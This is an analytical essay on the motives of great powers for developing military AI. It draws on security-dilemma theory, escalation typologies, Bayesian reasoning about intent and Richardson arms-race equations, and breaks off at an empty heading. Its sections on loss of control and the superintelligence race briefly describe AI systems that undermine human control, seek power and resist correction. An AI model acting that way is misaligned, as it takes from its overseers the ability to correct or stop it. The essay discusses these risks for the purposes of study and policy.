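# Why Great Powers Develop Military AI: Hostile Intent, Fear and Loss of Control

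## Hostile intent, fear and loss of control: what the question asks

The United States, China and Russia are all building artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces. Some of this software sorts satellite images or schedules repairs, some recommends targets, and some selects targets without human approval. Observers disagree about why the three governments want it. Some think the governments mean to coerce or conquer others and that AI is the newest way to do so. Others think each government arms because it fears its rivals. There are also more ordinary reasons, since soldiers are expensive, defence firms want contracts, and generals don't want their own service to fall behind in equipment. Whatever the motive, the people who command military AI may lose control of it, or of the wars in which they use it.

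A state's motive for arming matters because the right response depends on it. Hostile intent is the aim of coercing, conquering or harming another state for gain, whether or not that state is a threat. Theorists call a state with such aims greedy, in contrast to a security-seeking state, which arms because it fears attack and would accept the status quo if it felt safe. Reassurance may calm a security-seeking state, but a greedy one may see it as weakness. Threats can deter a greedy state, but they can also confirm a security-seeking state's fears.

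### What counts as military AI

Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, including in logistics, intelligence analysis and weapons. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a blueprint from a series of international summits, lists weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations and electronic warfare among the uses that may deserve particular attention.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions to a human commander. A prominent American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It processes battlefield data, including imagery and video, so that commanders can decide faster, according to the U.S. Army article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) that every American regional command already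 uses it, and the Pentagon plans to give it stable long-term funding.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Russia's V2U attack drone is probably one. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence describes its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). Russia has reportedly flown it in groups of two to about six (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). The claim of autonomy comes from Russia's enemy, whose specialists have examined the drone's parts. They should know the hardware well, but they can't tell from the parts alone how often the drone chooses its own targets.

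The border between the two categories is blurry, and governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), classifies weapons by the human operator's role. With a semi-autonomous weapon, such as certain guided missiles, a person picks the target and the machine attacks it. With a human-supervised weapon, the machine picks the target and a person can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon can pick and attack targets without a person to choose them or intervene. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in every case, but this does not mean a person has to control the weapon manually.

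*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that targeting software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The argument has some merit, because an officer who has only a few seconds to approve each name on a software-generated list is formally in charge but may have little real control.

### What a state wants and how harm comes about

Arguments about military AI often merge two questions. The first is what the state intends. The second is whether anyone chose the harm, if harm results. Any answer to the first can occur with any answer to the second, as four cases from the twentieth century illustrate.

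| | Leaders choose the harm | Nobody in charge chooses the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The state has hostile aims** | North Korea invades South Korea, 1950 | German bombers hit London by mistake, August 1940; Britain bombs Berlin the next night, and the Blitz follows |
| **The state mainly wants to be safe** | China enters the Korean War in late 1950, as hostile armies approach its border | A Soviet warning system reports an American missile attack that isn't happening, 1983; an officer disbelieves it |

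The 1983 case is a near miss. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats the incident as the most prominent public example of a machine error that nearly set off a nuclear war. Many people in Washington at the time would have moved the Soviet Union to the top row, but the false alarm would have been no less dangerous if they were right.

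A government that wants only to protect its coast could let AI-controlled air defences fire on their own, and the software could mistake a neighbour's patrol for an attack. A government bent on conquest could release a swarm of AI-controlled drones that sinks a neutral country's ship and brings that country into the war. A disaster is therefore weak evidence of hostile intent, and a government with good intentions could still cause one.

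### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

The outcome column needs finer divisions. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers significant. It distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation.

A government escalates deliberately when it intensifies a conflict knowing that the other side will see the step as an escalation. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War hoping to strangle the British economy, and accepted the risk of angering neutral states. The other side usually tries to deter such a step by making it look too harmful to the government considering it or too unlikely to work.

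Inadvertent escalation happens when an actor does something intentionally but does not foresee its effect on the other side. In 1950, American-led United Nations forces drove into North Korea. Their leaders considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the idea. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Historians still disagree about whether the line the UN forces crossed was the 38th parallel or the approach to the Chinese border. So the event listed in the table as Beijing's deliberate choice was inadvertent from Washington's side. Threats do little to prevent this kind of escalation, because the side about to escalate doesn't know it has a choice to make and needs information instead.

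Accidental escalation results from an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction, a navigation error or an unauthorised strike. The remedies are training, discipline and reliable equipment.

These remedies can work against each other. Forces that stand ready to deter an attack have more chances to cause an accident, while gestures that clear up misunderstandings can make a state look afraid to fight. The mechanisms can also combine, as in 1940, when a navigation error led to raids that both governments ordered on purpose. *Dangerous Thresholds* objects to the popular image of an escalation ladder because nobody climbs a ladder by accident. It instead compares escalation to people crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

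*Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back. When Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington did not retaliate. In January 2024 a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, but the United States and Iran did not go to war. The paper fairly corrects the idea that any incident can start a war. But its claim is mostly about wars that begin without any leader's authorisation, and China's leaders did authorise their entry into Korea. It was the other side that misjudged. Past restraint also depended on leaders having time to think, which faster weapons and software may take away.

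### Two senses of losing control

People who worry about "loss of control" may mean quite different things by it. In the older sense, leaders lose control over events in a crisis or war, even though every weapon might work perfectly. Khrushchev (1962), the Soviet leader, warned in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, at the height of the Cuban crisis, that if war broke out "it would not be in our power to stop it". He compared the two governments to men pulling on a knotted rope until even the man who tied the knot could not undo it.

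Loss of control over an AI system means that it acts in ways its operators don't intend and can't correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases more severe than ordinary unreliability, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

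Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of loss of control and proposed three degrees of it. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. They also found that defence documents use the phrase for other things, such as an enemy seizing a weapon or mishaps in air combat, so two officials who say they fear losing control may fear different things.

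The two senses of loss of control can overlap. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. A targeting system that fails during a crisis has no goal of taking over, but it may still leave a president unable to direct what happens next.

### Three fears

A state that fears a rival fears what the rival may do with its forces. Khrushchev gave this fear as his reason for arming Cuba, writing that the threat of an American attack constantly hung over the island. When each side's precautions alarm the other, theorists call the situation a security dilemma.

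A state can fear falling behind its rivals even when nobody expects an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, American defence officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Imbrie and Kania, in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, worry that militaries will rush unsafe or untested systems into use to gain an advantage. This fear is poor evidence of motive, because a state planning conquest would fear falling behind as much as any other.

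Both of these fears push a state to build military AI, but fear of its own systems may restrain it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the difficulty of checking that AI works as intended as a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. The same worry may have prompted the statements on human control that Washington and Beijing made in 2024 and 2026. One person can hold all these fears at once. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, refused the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Amodei granted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but said that today's best AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones.

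The Pentagon's directive reflects both the fear of losing control and the fear of a rival. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before anyone fields it, but the deputy secretary may waive that review in case of "urgent military need". At the nuclear level, the article on strategic stability suggests that which fear prevails depends on how safe a state already feels. A government that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to hand dangerous decisions to software, while one that expects to lose its missiles in the first minutes has more. If that is right, frightening a rival weakens the fear of losing control that might have led it to restrain its machines.

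### Why motives are hard to infer

Governments are made up of people with different aims. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, wanted to keep Britain out of the war. But he also ordered his army to carry out its mobilisation plan, which sent troops into Belgium and so triggered Britain's treaty commitment. Only the army could have explained this consequence to him. There is therefore no single answer to what "Germany" intended about Britain that month, and intent is no easier to identify in a modern state where generals, ministers and software companies want somewhat different things.

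A government's statements are also weak evidence of its intent. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, Kennedy complained that Moscow had given the most explicit assurances, in public and in private, that it was sending no offensive weapons to Cuba. American planes had photographed the missiles by then. Khrushchev replied the next day that everything in Cuba was there for defence. A government bent on conquest would have written the same letter, and so would a frightened ally of Cuba that expected nobody to believe the truth, so exposing a deception doesn't establish the motive behind it.

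Khrushchev had a point in arguing that a cannon is defensive when it guards a border and offensive when an army masses it to clear the way for infantry. AI makes it even harder to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because much of it is general-purpose software. A program that helps a commander find an invading column will also help to find the defenders' artillery. In the war in Ukraine, the invader's V2U drone appears to carry a sensor for navigating by terrain, and some of the defender's long-range drones reportedly have similar equipment.

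An act is useful evidence of a state's motives when greedy and security-seeking states differ in how likely they are to do it. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst starts by thinking a state is equally likely to be greedy or security-seeking. If 95% of greedy states and 90% of security-seeking ones would buy targeting software, seeing the purchase raises the probability of greed from 50% to about 51%. If 20% of greedy states and 60% of security-seeking ones would accept intrusive inspections, seeing the state accept lowers that probability from 50% to 25%. Acceptance is a costly signal, an act that reveals motives because a state with other motives would lose too much by imitating it.

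The available kinds of evidence vary in how well they meet this standard. Strategic theorists work out which acts ought to separate the two types of state, and mathematical models can show whether two states that would both prefer restraint may race anyway. In historical cases where the archives have opened, researchers can compare what leaders feared with what they said. Strategy documents and official statements reveal mainly what a government wants others to believe, though officers writing for one another may be franker. Spending, deployed weapons and export controls cost money and are harder to fake, but most of them fit several motives. Agreements, votes and refusals come closer to a costly signal, especially when a state turns down a limit that would have bound its rival equally, though even then it may simply distrust the inspectors. Wargames and experiments let researchers change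 one thing at a time, such as whether software makes a decision, and watch how the players react. They can show how pressure affects the participants, but very little about what the leaders in Beijing, Moscow or Washington want.

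## Strategic theory on why states arm

Political scientists explained how fear leads states to arm against one another long before military AI existed. John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side without a common authority acquire power because they fear being attacked or dominated. This makes the other groups less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Because no group can ever feel entirely safe, the competition continues even if no group wants what its neighbours have.

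The historian Herbert Butterfield had a very similar idea at about the same time. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion. Later theorists have mostly asked when the dilemma is severe or mild.

### How precautions become threats

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that states often threaten others when they protect themselves, whereas householders can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off other countries' trade and seize their colonies. British ministers before the First World War saw the German fleet as a weapon aimed at them, and Jervis thinks they were right. But they often overlooked that their own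 fleet threatened German trade, whether they meant it to or not.

A state can have reason to fear a rival that currently means no harm, because a government cannot bind its successors. Even if Beijing could verify that Washington wants its targeting software only for defence, it would still have to consider what the next president might do with it.

The dilemma is worse for a state that would lose more by wrongly trusting a rival. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show itself because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and could not, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was also about how much a state could lose by waiting. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead. Advocates of the programme replied that if the Russians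 got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People now have much the same argument about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Planners can also make the dilemma worse by the way they frame a choice. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The writer favoured building it after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but he never considered the case in which neither did.

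### Two models with opposite advice

A government that sees a rival arming has to choose between firmness and conciliation. In a 1976 book, Jervis described two ways to get this choice wrong, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarizes them for students.

In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another, expecting it to behave better. The target instead becomes frightened or angry and arms more. The first state decides it was too mild and punishes harder, until a minor quarrel becomes a war. In the deterrence model, the first state makes concessions, expecting the other state to be satisfied. The other state instead concludes that its threats worked and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, its rival doesn't believe it and goes too far.

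The spiral model implies that a state should make concessions, which suit a rival seeking security, while the deterrence model implies that it should make threats, which suit a greedy one. If China is building drone swarms because it fears American intervention near its coast, a larger American swarm programme will confirm that fear. But if China is building them to conquer Taiwan, American restraint will make the conquest easier. Neither model shows how to tell which motive a rival has.

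Leaders tend to believe that circumstances forced them to act harshly and to assume that the other side knows this, so they see malice when it reacts with hostility. But two governments can also arm against each other without making this mistake. A second course note from MIT OpenCourseWare reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception, and describes those that come from real competition for security as tragic. Hotlines, visits and franker talk may clear up a misunderstanding, but they do much less for two governments that understand each other well and are still in danger.

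The first course note also gives conditions for choosing between the models. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state sees any concession as weakness. But some aggressors sincerely believe they are victims, and conciliation may be safer with them. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong and when the thing conceded adds to its strength. Advanced computer chips add to a state's strength, while an apology or a seat at a conference does not.

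The historical record does not generally favor either model. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) points out that governments have ended up at war both by overestimating a rival's hostility and by underestimating it. The British politicians who tried to appease Hitler badly underestimated his hostility. Before 1914, two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, wrote opposing memoranda on what Germany wanted. More than seventy years later, Jervis still thought it uncertain whether the answer that guided British policy had been correct. If historians with access to the archives can't settle what Germany wanted, intelligence analysts assessing China or the United States today should not expect to do better.

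### Attack, defence and Jervis's four cases

In Jervis's 1978 account, two conditions determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance, which is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces, and whether it is better to strike first or to wait with the forces both sides already have. The answer about spending mostly affects arms races, and the answer about timing mostly affects crises.

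The other condition is whether observers can tell attacking forces from defending ones. Together the two conditions give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers can't tell attacking forces from defending ones** | The most dangerous case. Security-seeking states buy what aggressors buy, and may strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma is milder, since each side can restore its safety with a smaller increase than its rival's. Most of history looks like this. |
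| **Observers can tell them apart** | Security-seeking states can arm without alarming anyone, but aggression may pay. Aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy. | The safest case. Security-seeking states have no reason to buy attacking forces. |

In 1914, European states' decisions depended as much on what their generals believed about weapons as on the weapons themselves. Trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, but the generals thought attack was stronger, so each side hurried to mobilise before the other. Jervis argues that if they had known defence was stronger, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead.

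Most military AI is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Forts and fixed guns are easy to recognise as defensive because they can't move into a neighbour's territory. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Software is harder still, because the same program can serve an attacker or a defender. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply entangled and often work identically, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

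Whether AI favours attack or defence depends on the kind of fighting. On land in Ukraine, AI and drones appear to help the defender. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026), an opinion essay that relies largely on Ukrainian figures, describes a front that has become a zone twenty miles wide where soldiers in the open often survive for only minutes, and attributes 70 to 80% of Russian casualties to drones. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote for the RAND collection, guesses that better AI would favour defence in general. Attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground, and better sensors make them easier to hit.

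Long-range drones and cyber operations look less reassuring. Ukraine's longer-range drones reach targets up to a thousand miles away, and Ferguson notes that American weapons often cost orders of magnitude more than what they are meant to destroy. On Jervis's comparison of spending on attack and defence, that favours whoever sends the cheap drones. In cyber operations, Fearon sees two possibilities. If each side suspects that the other has penetrated its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work, and both may hesitate. If only one side can penetrate the other's systems, it could blind its opponent and gain a great deal in the short run.

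A war over Taiwan would combine these effects. An invasion fleet has to cross a strait in full view, which should help the defender, but only if the defender's sensors and launchers survive the first hours. Both sides would therefore have a reason to shoot early. That puts the United States and China closer to the most dangerous case than the Ukrainian front would suggest. Neither government can also learn from Ukraine what its rival believes about the balance between offense and defense, and in 1914 such beliefs mattered more than the balance itself.

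### Whether fear alone leads to a bid for dominance

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer assumed that no authority stands above states, that great powers can always do each other some harm, that none can be certain what the others intend, that survival is their first goal, and that their leaders think strategically. He concluded that a great power is safest when it is far stronger than every neighbour, so even one that wants only to survive will take power from others whenever it can do so without unacceptable losses.

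If Mearsheimer is right, motive matters much less in practice, because a frightened great power and a greedy one will behave alike. One of Jervis's historical cases supports this view. In 1799, France's leaders wanted only to keep the gains of the Revolution, but they believed they had to go on the offensive to protect them, so it made no difference to France's neighbours that the motive was fear.

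Charles Glaser disagrees about how often fear has this result. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), he accepts that states that want only security can end up competing and even at war. But he argues that this depends on the two conditions in Jervis's table, which change over time even though the lack of a world government is constant. When defence has the advantage, a state that seeks dominance to protect itself frightens its neighbours into arming and ends up no safer, so a sensible state will stop once it has enough arms to defend itself.

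Glaser also distinguishes security-seeking states from greedy ones, but a state can be both greedy and afraid. A government that wants Taiwan may also sincerely believe that the United States intends to wreck its economy. A rival would need to deter and reassure that government at the same time, and neither of Jervis's two models shows how to do both.

The disagreement between Mearsheimer and Glaser is partly testable. Mearsheimer's argument implies that no great power will turn down an advantage it could easily gain, while Glaser's implies that some will when the advantage would alarm others more than it protects the owner. If a state declined to build a useful AI weapon when no treaty required it to, that would be evidence against Mearsheimer's argument.

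### Preventive war

A state may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars typically begin when a dominant military power foresees a steep decline and decides to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Jervis's 1988 article gives several examples of similar reasoning. Austria and Germany attacked in 1914 largely because they thought events were moving against them, and Japan's leaders made a similar calculation in 1941. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Leaders accept such odds partly because people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so the prospect of decline can motivate them more than the prospect of conquest.

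Preventive wars are hard to classify by motive. Scholars have long debated whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to save a weakening ally. Jervis called the question somewhat misleading, because Germany's leaders thought war was the best way to do both.

In an AI race, a preventive attacker would aim at data centres, chip factories, power supplies or researchers, and might prefer sabotage to missiles. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the most relevant path from an AI race to war. But a state with a motive to attack would also have to conclude that attacking is a good idea despite the likely retaliation. Mueller adds that China's leaders might not even have the motive. They could leave American laboratories intact, let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then steal the results and try to put them to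 better use.

### Reasons that need neither hostility nor fear

Governments also arm for reasons that have little to do with other countries. Jervis noted in 1978 that cooperation becomes especially hard when arms makers and officers value weapons for their own sake. A navy may want autonomous ships because the air force has autonomous aircraft and the two compete for one budget. Legislators may support a weapons contract because the contractor employs their voters. Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera, writing separately in 1984, traced the faith in offensive strategy before 1914 partly to the interests of the officers who planned the campaigns.

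These interests don't always favour AI. Ferguson complains that the American armed forces and their main contractors remain attached to very expensive crewed ships, aircraft and tanks. An air force run by pilots will probably be more eager to buy drones that fly beside its pilots than drones that replace them. If organisational interests influence purchases, each service should buy what fits its habits, even where the threat calls for something else, and spending should continue after the threat has faded.

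Prestige has long been a motive for arming. In 1930, a French spokesman defined security broadly enough to include the nation's grandeur. In 1920, the US Navy's General Board declared that a nation "must advance or retrocede in world position". Leaders who think this way will want advanced AI because leading powers have it. Jervis warned that states that define security this way will almost surely clash, since they can't all lead.

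A shortage of soldiers may be the plainest reason to develop military AI. Ferguson reports that Russia was losing about 35,000 soldiers a month in 2026 and recruiting about 29,000. An army in that position wants machines whatever its war aims are. Even without a shortage, an uncrewed weapon can be smaller, faster, cheaper and disposable. Ferguson expects that governments less willing than Russia's to sacrifice soldiers will automate to spare them. Sparing soldiers would also remove one of the domestic restraints on attacking.

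The security dilemma is just as severe when a state arms for domestic reasons. If a minister backs a drone fleet to create jobs in his district, neighbouring states can't see that motive, and the drones would be just as dangerous to them if they could.

### What a build-up reveals

These theories can refine the earlier example of an analyst who thinks a state equally likely to be hostile or merely fearful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hostile states build up their military AI with probability 0.95 and fearful ones with probability 0.80. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hostility after seeing a build-up is

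0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

An analyst learns almost nothing about a state's intent from a single build-up. One who began with a 0.8 probability of hostile intent would move to 0.83, and one who began at 0.2 would move to 0.23. The two could watch the same factories for years and still disagree. Five build-ups would raise an estimate of 0.5 to 0.70 if each were independent evidence, but five purchases from one defence plan are not independent.

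If hostile states accept intrusive inspection with probability 0.1 and fearful ones with probability 0.5, acceptance lowers the probability of hostility from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. Refusal raises it only to 0.64, because half of the fearful states refuse too. If building and refusing are independent given a state's motive, a state that does both has about a 0.68 probability of being hostile. That would justify caution, but treating it as proof of hostility would be reckless.

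The theories affect the numbers used in the calculation. Rivalry between armed services, prestige and a shortage of recruits all make fearful states more likely to build. If these pressures raise the probability that a fearful state builds from 0.80 to 0.95, seeing a build-up does not change the probability that the state is hostile. A purchase is more informative in the lower row of Jervis's table, where fearful states could buy recognisably defensive weapons. If only 20% of them bought attacking weapons instead, seeing a state buy attacking weapons would raise the probability that it is hostile to 0.83.

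AI also weakens the inspection signal. Ferguson considers reliable verification nearly impossible because a government can hide or falsify software and training data. A hostile state that expects to fool inspectors has less reason to refuse them. If 40% of hostile states accepted, acceptance would lower the probability of hostility only to 0.44. So an agreement on military AI can be good evidence of motive only if cheating is difficult.

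### A race to superintelligence

In the theories above, the danger comes from other states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds a danger from the AI itself. It considers a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people.

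A country that races to develop AI may lose the race or provoke a war. Racing would speed up the automation of warfare and perhaps of nuclear decisions. It would leave each side unsure of the other's strength, because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles. It would also raise the fear of a sudden and permanent shift in power, the situation in which Copeland expects a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries could answer a strike on their data centres with nuclear weapons. But the researchers note that Washington risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and think it might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

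The remaining risk is that people lose control of the AI. Developers can reward a system for what it does without knowing why it does it, and a system with the wrong goals would have reason to seek power and resist correction. Racing makes this more likely because it shortens the time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to share what they learn. It also lets the least careful developer decide for everyone whether a system is safe. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would do so. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma between people and machines, in which each might strike first out of fear of the other, though both would prefer to cooperate.

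Fearon doubts that winning an AI race would bring dominance. Nuclear weapons let a weak country destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that security, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys all of a country's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

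A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and even a plan with only 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, would work about 37% of the time. The defender could make this harder by adding decoys and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can keep raising the risk, rather than a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins.

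Rendall and colleagues answer that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make leaders quick to attack. Fearon largely agrees. He expects states to respond to improved AI with costly and sometimes dangerous arms programmes, and he thinks mutual fear in a crisis is more likely to cause nuclear war than a planned attack is. Rendall and colleagues also object to his doubt that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. They argue that a threat may be probable even if it is hard to imagine, and that people found viruses hard to conceive of before modern medicine. This objection is fair but limited, because Fearon's chapter is about what a state could do with AI. He writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves.

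The two positions are therefore more compatible than they seem in the exchange. If Fearon is right, the winner of an AI race gains less than the racers expect, while the danger of losing control is unchanged. His argument weakens the case for racing, but it would do little to stop a race if leaders didn't believe it.

Some people accept the danger of losing control and want to race anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could slow down at the critical moment and use the time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China stands by while the United States pulls ahead, and if Washington then uses its lead for safety. Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in the collection on the AGI race. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, and that a faster, more open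 race would shorten it. But Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed makes developers cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and racing tends to make governments secretive.

Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing to superintelligence yet, and they attribute much of the American talk of a race to lobbying by technology companies. They worry that this talk could frighten Beijing into racing, which would be a spiral in Jervis's sense.

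Rendall and colleagues also see an opportunity for cooperation. No state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues believe that similar openness about AI would signal peaceful intentions. The signal would probably be weak, because a government bent on conquest has just as much reason to want its rival's AI under control. Observers could learn more from a state slowing its own programme, because a government bent on conquest would give up far more by doing so.

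## Mathematical models of arms races

States with different motives should respond differently when a rival holds back. Mathematical models make this precise and also show why two governments that would both prefer restraint may race anyway. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, developed the oldest of these models. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews later research on his model.

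### Richardson's equation

Richardson treated an arms race as a process of action and reaction. If x is a state's stock of arms and y is its rival's, the state's stock changes at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g.

Here k is how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms. The cost of arms, a, which Richardson called fatigue, slows the build-up as the state's own stock grows. The term g, which he called grievance, is a constant push to arm that doesn't depend on the rival's arms, so it can just as well stand for ambition. The rival has an equation of the same form.

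If the two states are identical and a is greater than k, both stop building when their arms reach g/(a − k). If k is greater than a, every increase provokes a bigger one and arms grow without limit. Richardson suggested that this growth could lead to war, though Smith points out that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two ambitious states each have a = 1, k = 0.2 and g = 8. Their arms levels settle at 8/0.8 = 10. Two fearful states with a = 1, k = 0.8 and g = 2 settle at 2/0.2 = 10. An analyst who only counted weapons could not tell the two arms races apart.

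If the rival then cuts its arms to 5 and keeps them there, the ambitious state settles at 9 (0.2 × 5 + 8) and the fearful one at 6 (0.8 × 5 + 2). The two states had equal levels of arms before the cut, so the difference between them becomes visible only in how they respond to it.

Watching the build-up for longer may not help. Two states with a = 1.6, k = 0.8 and g = 8 would follow the same path from zero to 10 as the ambitious pair, because only the difference between a and k matters when both sides build up equally. But if its rival stopped at 5, one of these states would settle at 7.5, while a state from the ambitious pair would settle at 9. Analysts can't separate reaction from cost until the two sides' arms levels diverge.

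Even a clear response to restraint doesn't prove that a state is acting out of fear. A state that plans an invasion can also have a high k, because it needs more arms when the defender has more. If it cuts its forces after the defender does, it may only need fewer to win. Similarly, g may come from a defence industry that wants orders rather than from foreign ambition. The test shows whether a state is reacting to its rival, but an analyst would need other evidence to say why, such as whether the weapons the state keeps are the ones an invasion would require.

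Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even if each pair is stable. If three of the fearful states each reacted fully to both of the others, each one's total reaction would be 1.6 against a cost of 1, and arms would grow without limit. Three of the ambitious states would settle at about 13.3. The United States, China and Russia don't fit this model exactly, since China and Russia presumably react much less to each other than to the United States. But Russia could still strain an agreement between Washington and Beijing if it kept building arms.

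### Whether the equation fits real arms races

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the unstable version of the equation predicts. Smith objects that the same curve could come from arms industries growing inside each country without any reaction to the enemy, or from both sides responding to someone else. Dieter Senghaas, who studied the histories of individual weapons, thought the idea of action and reaction highly dubious and believed that domestic forces drove armament policy.

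India and Pakistan's military spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted a stable equation of Richardson's type fairly well, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Smith concludes that there is only limited evidence of such stable relationships anywhere. Estimates change with the exchange rate the researcher uses, and the coefficients are hard to interpret. A high value of *a* might reflect either a strained economy or a government that adjusts quickly to the level of arms it wants.

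Military AI would be an even harder test for Richardson's model. It is unclear what x should measure, since two countries can get very different results from the same budget. The model also assumes that arms don't get cheaper or more effective as a state acquires more of them, but a state can copy an AI program for almost nothing. Smith cites Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argued that arms races in technologies with increasing returns could have several equilibria, some with far more arms than others. Arms control might then move two states from an equilibrium with many arms to one with fewer, where they would stay.

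Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theorists instead assume that each government works out its best choice given what it expects its rival to do.

### How fear of catastrophe changes the game

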